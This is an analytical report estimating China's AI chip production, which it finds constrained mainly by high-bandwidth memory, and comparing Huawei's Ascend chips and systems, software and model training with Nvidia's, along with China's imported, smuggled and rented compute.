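Manufacturers make HBM by thinning ordinary computer memory (DRAM) chips, stacking eight or more of them and connecting the layers through tiny vertical holes filled with metal. The layers can crack, warp or bond badly, and one bad layer can spoil the stack. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that about 35 percent of the DRAM chips CXMT makes for eight-layer HBM3 are functional, and that about 70 percent of the output survives stacking and packaging. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall yield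 of about 25 percent.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM gives more than three times as many bits and, during the current memory shortage, earns a higher margin. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and the prospectus for its stock-market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect HBM to take 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they assume that the government will push CXMT to support China's AI industry. CXMT's technology is also improving. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, reported that CXMT had started mass-producing its fifth generation of DRAM in September, though the products it announced were for ordinary memory.

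Until now, a stockpile has filled most of the gap. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 controls and their enforcement. Epoch AI estimated how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

- Each stack holds 16 gigabytes (GB), and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or about 166 million GB.
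- Huawei used about 122 million GB for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, assuming that a fifth of the memory went into chips that failed in packaging.
- The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, for a total of 430,000. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026.

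Beijing's negotiating position also suggests that memory is the bottleneck. In the 2025 trade talks, according to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI built its production estimate from the supply of each kind of memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
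|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |
| Total | 1.5 million | |

These chips add up to 880,000 H100e. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips add up to 23 million H100e, about 26 times as much, because Nvidia makes roughly four times as many chips and each does on average six to seven times as much arithmetic. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share would still be only 6 percent.

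Half of the chips avoid the HBM shortage. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones, which CXMT already makes in volume. This memory has lower bandwidth than HBM, but Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt before it starts to answer, and bandwidth matters less at that stage.

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. But Epoch AI took its figure of 750,000 for the 950PR from Huawei's reported shipping plans, so the match is weaker evidence than if Epoch AI had worked from memory supply alone. The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls them highly speculative.

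### Is SMIC also a bottleneck?

Die sizes and yields give a rough idea of how many wafers this output needs. At the low yield of 35 percent, and with a fifth of chips lost in packaging, the 950PRs and 950DTs would take about 4,400 wafers a month. At 18 percent yield, the 910Cs would take about 6,300 more, for a total of about 11,000. This assumes that SMIC made all the 910C dies, although Huawei may still have some that TSMC made.

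Huawei's AI chips need less than a fifth of SMIC's advanced wafers if SMIC can process 60,000 a month, but more than half if it can process just under 20,000, and Huawei's phone chips compete for the rest. Patel and colleagues firmly support the higher estimate, and calculated that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". They probably meant per year, since 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million of the 910C's dies, even if every die works.

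Smaller companies may find logic harder to get than memory. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) describe SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. This is consistent with the evidence on HBM, because Huawei, one of SMIC's most important customers, can run short of memory before logic dies, while a start-up that can't get capacity at SMIC has no logic dies to pair with memory.

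### Output with only Chinese HBM

Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make with no foreign HBM and no substitute memory. It used SemiAnalysis's forecasts of CXMT's HBM wafer production but treated them as rates that CXMT reaches only at the end of each year. It then allowed five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Together, these two adjustments cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters. Epoch AI assumed Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM would fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers took more.

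| Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, by memory bandwidth | 1.4% | 3.2% |

Huawei's output on this basis grows from roughly 120,000 H100 equivalents in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028, while Nvidia's approaches 100 million. China's memory supply catches up quickly, but Nvidia's newer chips perform so much more computation per gigabyte of memory that Huawei's share of total compute rises only from about 0.5% to 1%. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges, Nvidia's output remains more than 20 times Huawei's.

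The 2028 figures depend on chips that do not exist yet. Epoch AI assumed that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have 256 GB of memory, but reported figures range from 192 GB to 1,000 GB. If each chip needs more memory, the same supply of HBM would make fewer chips, and Nvidia's advantage would shrink. Huawei has also sped up its published plans, and the Ascend 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than first planned. Somala and Bye took the faster schedule into account and still expect Huawei to be around four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and compute production through 2030.

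This scenario is not a forecast of Huawei's total output. Huawei can keep making chips like the 950PR, and smuggling will probably continue. But if packaging or logic dies run short before memory does, even the Chinese-HBM figures will be too high.

### Why production estimates differ

Published figures for Huawei's 2025 output have varied by a factor of four. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and other sources expected Huawei to make 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 805,000, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Figures for 2024 also differed, with reports giving Huawei's production as 200,000 and SemiAnalysis counting 507,000 shipped.

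Foreign parts explain much of the difference. Huawei had the stockpiled HBM and nearly 3 million logic dies that TSMC made for it before the supply stopped. A count of finished chips includes those built with these parts. The Commerce figure may have been closer to what Chinese factories could make on their own, but it was a poor guide to how many chips Chinese companies could buy.

Forecasts for 2026 vary just as much. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, that many dies would be enough for up to 800,000 chips.

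| Estimate for 2026 | Date | Huawei AI chips | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 | not given |
| Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | 2025 | about 600,000 (910C only) | not given |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 1 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 2 million | 4 to 5% |
| Epoch AI, median | September 2026 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

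The lowest and latest estimates roughly agree on how many chips China can make with its own HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimates 240,000 chips using Chinese HBM. Most of the other 1.26 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate use stockpiled HBM or no HBM. Patel and colleagues had expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, and they considered phone-type memory unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei has since built a chip around similar memory.

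McGuire started from public estimates of chip production rather than from memory supply. His median case assumed 400,000 chips in 2025, about half of what Epoch AI now estimates, while his high case of 800,000 was close to correct. People who think Washington underestimates Chinese industry can fairly cite this error. But it barely changed the comparison with Nvidia, because McGuire's high case and Epoch AI's median both put Huawei at about 4 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2026.

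The Institute for Progress's 10-to-1 ratio is much lower than the ratio of Nvidia's annual output to Huawei's because it covers the compute available to developers, which in China includes many Nvidia chips.

### Other designers in both countries

Cambricon is Huawei's most prominent Chinese rival in AI chips, and Patel and colleagues report that its products are especially popular with ByteDance. Baidu and Alibaba design chips largely for their own data centres, and Biren and MetaX are among the smaller companies that specialise in AI chips. If Huawei accounts for 80 percent of Chinese production, the other companies add about 220,000 H100e in 2026, bringing China's total to 1.1 million.

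China's smaller AI chip designers depend on the same few suppliers, so a new designer does not necessarily add to national output. Biren's BR100, for example, was by some accounts the fastest AI chip on the market when it was released in 2022, but Biren never made it in large quantities and lost access to TSMC after the United States blacklisted it in 2023. By March 2026, Biren was preparing a new design for Hua Hong's 7 nm line. The smaller designers would benefit more from extra factory capacity of this kind than from another good design.

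Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium, and AMD sells accelerators that compete with Nvidia's. Their memory use gives a rough estimate of how much computing power they add. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026, and most of the rest goes into these other chips. If they do half as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Nvidia's, they add about 11 million H100e. American companies would then produce about 34 million H100e a year, roughly 30 times China's total.

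### How wrong would the estimates have to be?

To match Nvidia in 2026, Huawei would have to make 26 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, and 13 times as much to reach half of Nvidia's output. Ordinary estimation errors are not that large. Even if Huawei made 3 million chips rather than 1.5 million, other Chinese designers added a quarter to that total, and Nvidia made a fifth less than expected, China would produce 2.2 million H100e against Nvidia's 18.4 million, about an eightfold gap.

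In the best case for China, memory stops being a constraint. The table shows what SMIC could produce in that case if it used every advanced wafer for Ascend 950 dies and still lost a fifth of chips in packaging. The percentages compare each result with Nvidia's 23 million H100e.

| SMIC's advanced capacity | 35% yield | 66% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 wafers a month | 2.5 million H100e (11%) | 4.6 million (20%) |
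| 60,000 wafers a month | 7.4 million (32%) | 13.8 million (60%) |

The highest figure would greatly change the comparison, and it explains why some analysts take SMIC's expansion so seriously. But reaching it would require making no phone chips on those lines, and the finished chips would need more than 100 times as much HBM as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese makers in 2026. Patel and colleagues estimated more cautiously that, with enough HBM, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 3.8 million H100e, or 17 percent of Nvidia's output.

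CXMT could not supply that much memory by 2028 either. Wang and colleagues expect it to have capacity for about 500,000 wafers a month by then, five times what they expect it to use for HBM. If CXMT used all of that capacity for HBM, doubled its yield and supplied only Huawei, Huawei's output would be about 15 million H100e, or 15 percent of Nvidia's that year. CXMT, China's largest memory producer, would then have nothing left for phone and computer makers. Smuggling on a huge scale would not be enough either, since Epoch AI calculates that ten times the domestic supply of HBM would bring Huawei to about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

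McGuire reached a similar conclusion from the number of chips. He calculated that even if Huawei made 100 times as many by 2027, it would produce less than half as much compute as Nvidia.

A much smaller error could matter if the aim is one very large cluster rather than national output. Huawei's 880,000 H100e for 2026 would provide about four-fifths of the compute of Colossus 2. Without the 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training, about 500,000 H100e would remain, a little under half of that site's compute. If Beijing gave a single developer every suitable chip Huawei made in a year, that developer could have a cluster several times larger than any Chinese site Epoch AI has documented. Other Chinese companies would then have to rely on imported, rented or older chips.

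## How do Chinese AI chips and systems compare with Nvidia's?

Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about a fifth of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300 at 8-bit precision, but half its memory and half its memory bandwidth. Huawei tries to make up the difference by linking many more chips into one system. These systems are already good enough for running models, and DeepSeek now serves users on the 950DT at large scale. Training is harder. Chinese companies have trained large models on domestic chips, but they have not published enough to show how efficient the training was, and the leading developers still seem to use Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

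### The chips on paper

| Chip (year) | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | 4-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit gigaflops per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (2025) | none (0.75 at 16 bits) | none | 128 | 3.2 | no chip price |
| Ascend 950PR (2026) | 0.92 | 1.8 | 128 | 1.6 | 70 to 80 |
| Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 1.03 | 2.0 | 144 | 4 | about 50 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 2.0 | none | 80 | 3.35 | about 90 |
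| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | about 125 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 | no chip price |

The table lists manufacturers' peak floating-point speeds, not measured results. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* compiles the 950-series figures from Huawei's white paper. The table uses the fastest version of each chip, but Huawei also sells versions with fewer working cores. It originally announced 1 petaflop at 8 bits for the 950PR, but the first product to use the chip, the Atlas 350 card, reaches only 0.80 petaflops.

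The prices are less certain than the speeds. Epoch AI assumed $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, which has no authoritative price. According to Reuters reporting summarised by the Chinese business site Huxiu, quotes for the 950DT rose 20 to 50 percent in the two months to October 2026, and the price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 (about $11,800). At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the B300 offers 2.4 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. If the 950DT cost $30,000, the B300 would offer 3.6 times as much.

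The comparison also depends on precision. The B300 runs 2.7 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the Ascend 950 only doubles its speed. At 4 bits, the B300 therefore delivers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar, even at the lower price for the 950DT. The two chips offer about the same bandwidth per dollar.

### Why the gap is smaller in bandwidth

Huawei trails Nvidia by more in 8-bit arithmetic speed than in memory bandwidth, mainly because the 950DT pairs a small amount of logic with relatively fast memory. Arithmetic speed depends heavily on how many transistors fit into the package, and SMIC's lower density and the 950's small logic dies both reduce that number. Bandwidth depends more on the number and quality of the memory stacks. Epoch AI adds that bandwidth has historically improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, so being several years behind leaves Huawei with a smaller deficit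 in bandwidth. This explains little of the difference at 8 bits, since the B300 has about 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth.

When a B300 or a 950DT generates text for one user, it spends most of its time waiting for memory. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model does roughly two operations per active parameter, and each parameter takes up one byte at 8-bit precision. The chip therefore does about two operations for every byte it reads. In the time it takes to read a byte, a B300 could do about 620 operations and a 950DT about 260.

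If a chip serves many users together, it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. In this simplified model, the 950DT reaches its arithmetic limit at about 130 users and the B300 at about 310. The B300 has twice the bandwidth, so it is twice as fast with fewer than 130 users, and its advantage grows towards a factor of five with more. In practice, the chip also has to read each user's conversation history, which makes bandwidth more important.

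Arithmetic speed matters more than memory bandwidth for training and for processing prompts, because the chip can work on thousands of tokens at once. The head of Huawei's Ascend business claims, according to TrendForce, that the Atlas 350 is about 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. That is roughly right for 8-bit arithmetic, but the H20 has nearly three times the memory bandwidth, so the Atlas 350 should be better at processing prompts and the H20 at generating answers.

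Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, compared the 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, which combines B300s with Nvidia's own central processors. Cunningham estimated that, per AI chip, the GB300 has about twice the memory and bandwidth, generates about three times as much text, and does eight to ten times as much useful work when training a leading model. These estimates come from a model of the hardware, not side-by-side tests. The estimated training gap is larger than the fivefold gap in peak speed because Cunningham expects Ascend chips to lose more time to communication delays, failures and restarts.

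### Huawei's roadmap to 2029

At Huawei's annual conference in September 2025, Xu set out the company's original plan in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). A year later, Huawei brought part of it forward. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the new dates for the 960 series.

| Chip | 2025 plan | 2026 plan | Target speed at 8 and 4 bits (petaflops) | Target bandwidth (TB/s) |
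|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2 and 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | about 8 at 4 bits | not given |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4 and 8 (2025 plan) | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | not in plan | 2029 | about double the 970 | higher than the 970 |

Huawei originally planned a single Ascend 960, and the table lists its targets under the 960DT. The 8 petaflops for the 960PR is inferred from Shilov (2026). *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* reported that the chip's 4-bit speed would be double earlier expectations. Somala and Bye describe the updated goal as a sevenfold improvement over two generations. If that refers to 4-bit speed, the 970 would reach about 14 petaflops, slightly more than a B300.

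Huawei's record so far gives the dates some credibility. The Atlas 350 went on sale on schedule in March 2026, and DeepSeek was using the 950DT by 1 December, within the planned quarter. But a launch date does not show how many chips customers can buy.

One way to test Epoch AI's estimate of a three- to four-year lag is to find when Nvidia first shipped a chip with similar specifications:

- **8-bit arithmetic.** The 960DT should match the H100 in early 2027, a little over four years after the H100 began shipping.
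- **4-bit arithmetic.** Epoch AI expected the 970, at 8 petaflops, to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, about four years after the B200's launch in late 2024. If the 960PR reaches the same speed in the third quarter of 2027, the lag will be slightly under three years.
- **Bandwidth.** The 960DT should overtake the B200's 8 terabytes a second in early 2027, a little over two years after the B200's launch.

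A lag of three to four years is therefore about right for arithmetic speed, but too long for memory bandwidth if Huawei meets its targets. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead in peak speed to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, which matches the ratio of Rubin to the Ascend 950. Huawei's faster schedule would reduce that lead to about nine times, the ratio of Rubin to the 960DT.

Huawei would still be well behind Nvidia at the end of the decade. If the 980 doubles the original target for the 970, it will have about 8 petaflops at 8 bits in 2029, less than half of what Rubin offers in 2026. LogicFolding, Huawei's planned method of stacking layers of logic, will not reach its AI chips until 2030.

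### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei compares best with Nvidia at the level of whole systems. Liao argues in *Huawei’s Interconnect Bet* that Ascend shouldn't be judged as a chip-for-chip substitute for Nvidia, because large models run on many chips that constantly exchange data. If the links are slow, even very fast chips sit idle much of the time. Huawei uses its decades of experience with optical networks for telecom companies to build larger groups of tightly connected chips than Nvidia does.

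CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei launched in 2025, is the most established example. It has 16 racks, of which 12 hold 32 Ascend 910Cs each and four hold network equipment. Liao compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 chips:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
| High-bandwidth memory (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 |
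| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 |

The Huawei system does more arithmetic and has much more memory than Nvidia's, but it needs more than five times as many chips and nearly four times as much power. Lockwood gives the Huawei system's price as $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip including the network.

Both systems have a non-blocking network, which means all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they are sending it to. This is easy when every chip plugs into the same set of switches, but a switch has a limited number of ports. To connect more chips, engineers add a second layer of switches to link those in the first. Each first-layer switch then has to reserve half its ports for traffic to the second layer, or that traffic will queue.

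A network of 64-port switches can connect 64 chips with one layer, 2,048 with two and about 65,500 with three. The number of switch ports needed per chip rises from one with a single layer to three with two layers and five with three layers. Longer links also need optical modules, because copper cables cannot carry such fast signals very far. Each module costs money, uses power and can fail. CloudMatrix 384 has 6,912 of them, or 18 per chip. At that rate, 8,192 chips would need about 147,000 modules, before allowing for the 950DT's faster links.

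Huawei's larger design, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, therefore does not provide full-speed connections between every pair of chips. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods to make 8,192. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, while traffic between distant chips shares links that can become congested. Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte a second per chip is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how the whole network performs.

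Nvidia's larger clusters have a hierarchy too. A chip in a GB300 rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to other chips in its rack, but only 100 to chips outside it. Huawei's network could do better for work that spreads across several hundred or a few thousand chips, possibly including mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. A large system can spread the experts over more chips, so each chip stores and runs fewer. But the software has to keep most of the traffic local, or the extra communication cancels out the benefit.

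A system's peak speed cannot exceed the sum of its chips' peak speeds. A full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have about 8 exaflops at 8 bits, as much as 22 racks of B300s or six to seven racks of Rubins. The machine Huawei showed in July 2026 was smaller. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布*, reports that it had 1,024 chips and 1 exaflop, less than the roughly 1.26 exaflops of a single Rubin rack. Huawei's machine was the size of one pod, so it did not test the layer of switches that joins pods.

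Huawei has also scaled down its plans for the next generation. In 2025 it announced an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips, but the Atlas 960E that Huawei (2026) launched in September has up to 4,096. Huawei says the 960E's new optical components replace 48,000 conventional modules and double the time the system runs without a fault, but the system is not due until the second half of 2027.

The smaller systems are in wide use. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C. 董 applies the same number to the 950, which is unlikely because a thousand 1,024-chip systems would need about a million 950s, more than three times as many 950DTs as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

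### CANN and CUDA

Developers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a collection of programming tools and ready-made routines that Nvidia has refined for nearly two decades. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, first released in 2018. Such software determines how to divide a calculation among chips, when to move data and how to keep the processors busy, so it can matter as much as a new generation of hardware. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, a GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for serving models and 9,228 with another.

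Epoch AI judges Huawei's CANN software to be years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Part of the problem was that earlier Ascend chips required a style of programming that did not suit code written for Nvidia chips. The Ascend 950 adds support for CUDA's style, in which a programmer writes instructions for one small task and the chip runs thousands of copies in parallel. Huawei has also made CANN open source and connected it to common tools such as PyTorch.

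Chinese AI companies are writing some of the software for Huawei's Ascend chips themselves. DeepSeek has released libraries that let developers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips. In October 2026 it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models, which also supports both, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). Epoch AI thinks this could start a cycle in which developers find problems, Huawei fixes them and more developers switch to Ascend. But it finds that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

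### Running models on Ascend

The best evidence for Ascend comes from DeepSeek's own service. On 1 December 2026 the company released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the 950DT, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives DeepSeek's measurements from live traffic. Prompts averaged 98,440 tokens, and users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of an answer, then each received about 138 tokens a second.

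Each chip processed new prompt text at about 26,000 tokens a second. DeepSeek also reports a figure of 929,600, which includes text the system had already processed and stored. Stored text made up 97.2 percent of the input, so an average prompt had only about 2,800 new tokens, which helps explain the short wait. The measurements show that the 950DT can support a fast commercial service, but working out how many Ascends equal one B300 would require matching figures for Nvidia chips.

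According to Cunningham's account of a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company's allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips was equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham considers this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models but too favourable to Huawei for training them.

Cunningham also estimated that 16,000 chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash, compared with demand of perhaps 3 to 10 trillion from DeepSeek's paying customers. DeepSeek may have many more chips by now. The Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) links to an unconfirmed September headline that put DeepSeek's purchases at 160,000 Huawei chips.

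### Training models on Chinese chips

In pre-training, usually the most expensive stage of training, a model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training then improves its behaviour, often by having it generate many answers and rewarding the good ones. Ascend is better suited to post-training than to pre-training because much of post-training consists of generating text.

DeepSeek's first known attempt to train a major model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. Epoch AI says Huawei sent engineers to help train R2, but the team could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Reuters reported that Ascend chips did some of the training for V4, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026. As Cunningham describes them, neither that report nor Huawei's statement shows that DeepSeek used Ascend for pre-training.

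Other companies say they have gone further. Huawei reported that it trained its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascend chips and used about 30 percent of their peak speed. The delivery company Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Cunningham estimated that its training took about 10²⁵ operations, based on six operations for each active parameter and token, 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens.

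Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. That rules out the 910C and the 950 series and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Assuming the chips achieved the same 30 percent as in Huawei's Pangu run, Cunningham estimates that the final training run took about 33 days. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier version of the model after an error, but it has not disclosed how long the run took or how much time it lost to failures.

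Meituan's account of the LongCat run is plausible, and if it is accurate, domestic chips can handle large-scale pre-training. But the finished model scored below the leading models in independent tests, and analysts quoted in AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) said that training in China still often relies on American chips. Cunningham finds that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, appear to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

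A model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 would be a more demanding test. Cunningham estimates that its pre-training required 2.4 times as much computation as LongCat's. The final run would take about 49 days (range 33 to 146) on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on the same number of GB300s. Experiments and post-training can take several times as much compute as the final run, so the whole project would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. The roughly 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would be enough for three to six such projects, but only if Chinese companies used none of them to serve customers.

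## How much foreign computing power does China still get?

By ChinaTalk's central estimates, Chinese companies got about two-thirds of their available compute in spring 2026 from foreign chips they had bought, smuggled or rented. Much of the remaining third came from Huawei chips built around foreign parts. Washington has tried to shrink this foreign supply to slow Chinese AI, and Beijing has tried to shrink part of it to make room for Chinese chipmakers. In December 2026, rented chips alone still gave Chinese companies about twice as much compute as the chips Huawei makes in a year.

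| Channel | Estimated size (H100e) | Range | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 by spring 2026 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips; no approval for Blackwell chips |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 by spring 2026 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Illegal |
| Dies TSMC made for Huawei | about 1.1 million | not given | Supply stopped in 2024; stricter checks since January 2025 |
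| Remote access | about 1.7 million by December 2026 | 600,000 to 1.8 million in spring 2026 | Large rentals abroad need a licence; existing services have until February 2027 to get one |

The first, second and fourth rows come from ChinaTalk's count, except for the December figure for remote access. The TSMC dies in the third row went into Huawei chips, which ChinaTalk already counts as Chinese, so adding that row to ChinaTalk's total would count them twice.

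### Licensed sales from the H20 to the H200

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company it needed one. Later that year, the government announced that it would grant the licences. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip with reduced performance. The stated purpose was to promote Chinese alternatives, though the think tank thought Beijing might also be refusing these chips in the hope of getting better ones.

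The better chip under discussion was the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300. According to press reports, it would have had one processor die instead of the B300's two and four stacks of HBM instead of eight, and would have cost about half as much. It would have had more than 12 times the processing power of the H20. In November 2025 the Trump administration decided not to allow its export.

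A month later the administration settled on the H200, the best chip of the previous generation. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that the H200 had almost six times the processing power of the H20, and about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used chips of the H200's generation.

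On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into a rule. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, and it now reviews each application on its merits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as a broader willingness to trade strict exclusion for managed access. The conditions are demanding:

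- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the volume shipped for use in the United States, according to the text in the Federal Register (2026).
- Sales may not divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The buyer has to screen the people who will use the chips remotely, and the applicant has to give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of remote users from China and several other countries.

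IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that H200 sales at the cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline. Just 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much compute as Colossus 2 had in March 2026.

Later estimates show no jump of that size. In a December 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, Pilz and Khan estimate that Chinese companies have remote access to about 670,000 B300e, roughly a third of all the compute they can use. That implies a total of about 2 million B300e, or 5 million H100e, which is about 80 percent more than ChinaTalk's spring estimate of 2.8 million H100e. The increase includes Chinese-made chips and new rentals as well as imports.

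The same figures give a rough upper limit on H200 deliveries. About 3.3 million H100e would be inside China, 1.5 million more than in ChinaTalk's count. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Chinese chipmakers would have supplied around 700,000 of the difference over eight months. The other 800,000 would have to include all H200 deliveries, as well as newly smuggled chips, older chips that ChinaTalk missed and any differences between the two methods. The number of H200s could therefore be far below 800,000. None of the large Chinese sites for which Epoch AI gives detailed figures is listed as using H200s.

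Beijing's attitude probably matters as much as the American conditions. The Institute for Progress had expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia chips to be brief or limited, because Huawei could not meet the demand. On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance. The licences were still available, and Rhodium Group considered it possible that Washington would withdraw them.

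### Smuggled chips and memory

The best-known early estimate, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 is 312,000 H100e. The first figure counts chips and the second converts them to a common unit, so the two are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that smuggling grew more slowly than American chip production, which the Institute for Progress estimates roughly quadrupled from 2024 to 2025. If SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China is right, the true total is several times ChinaTalk's.

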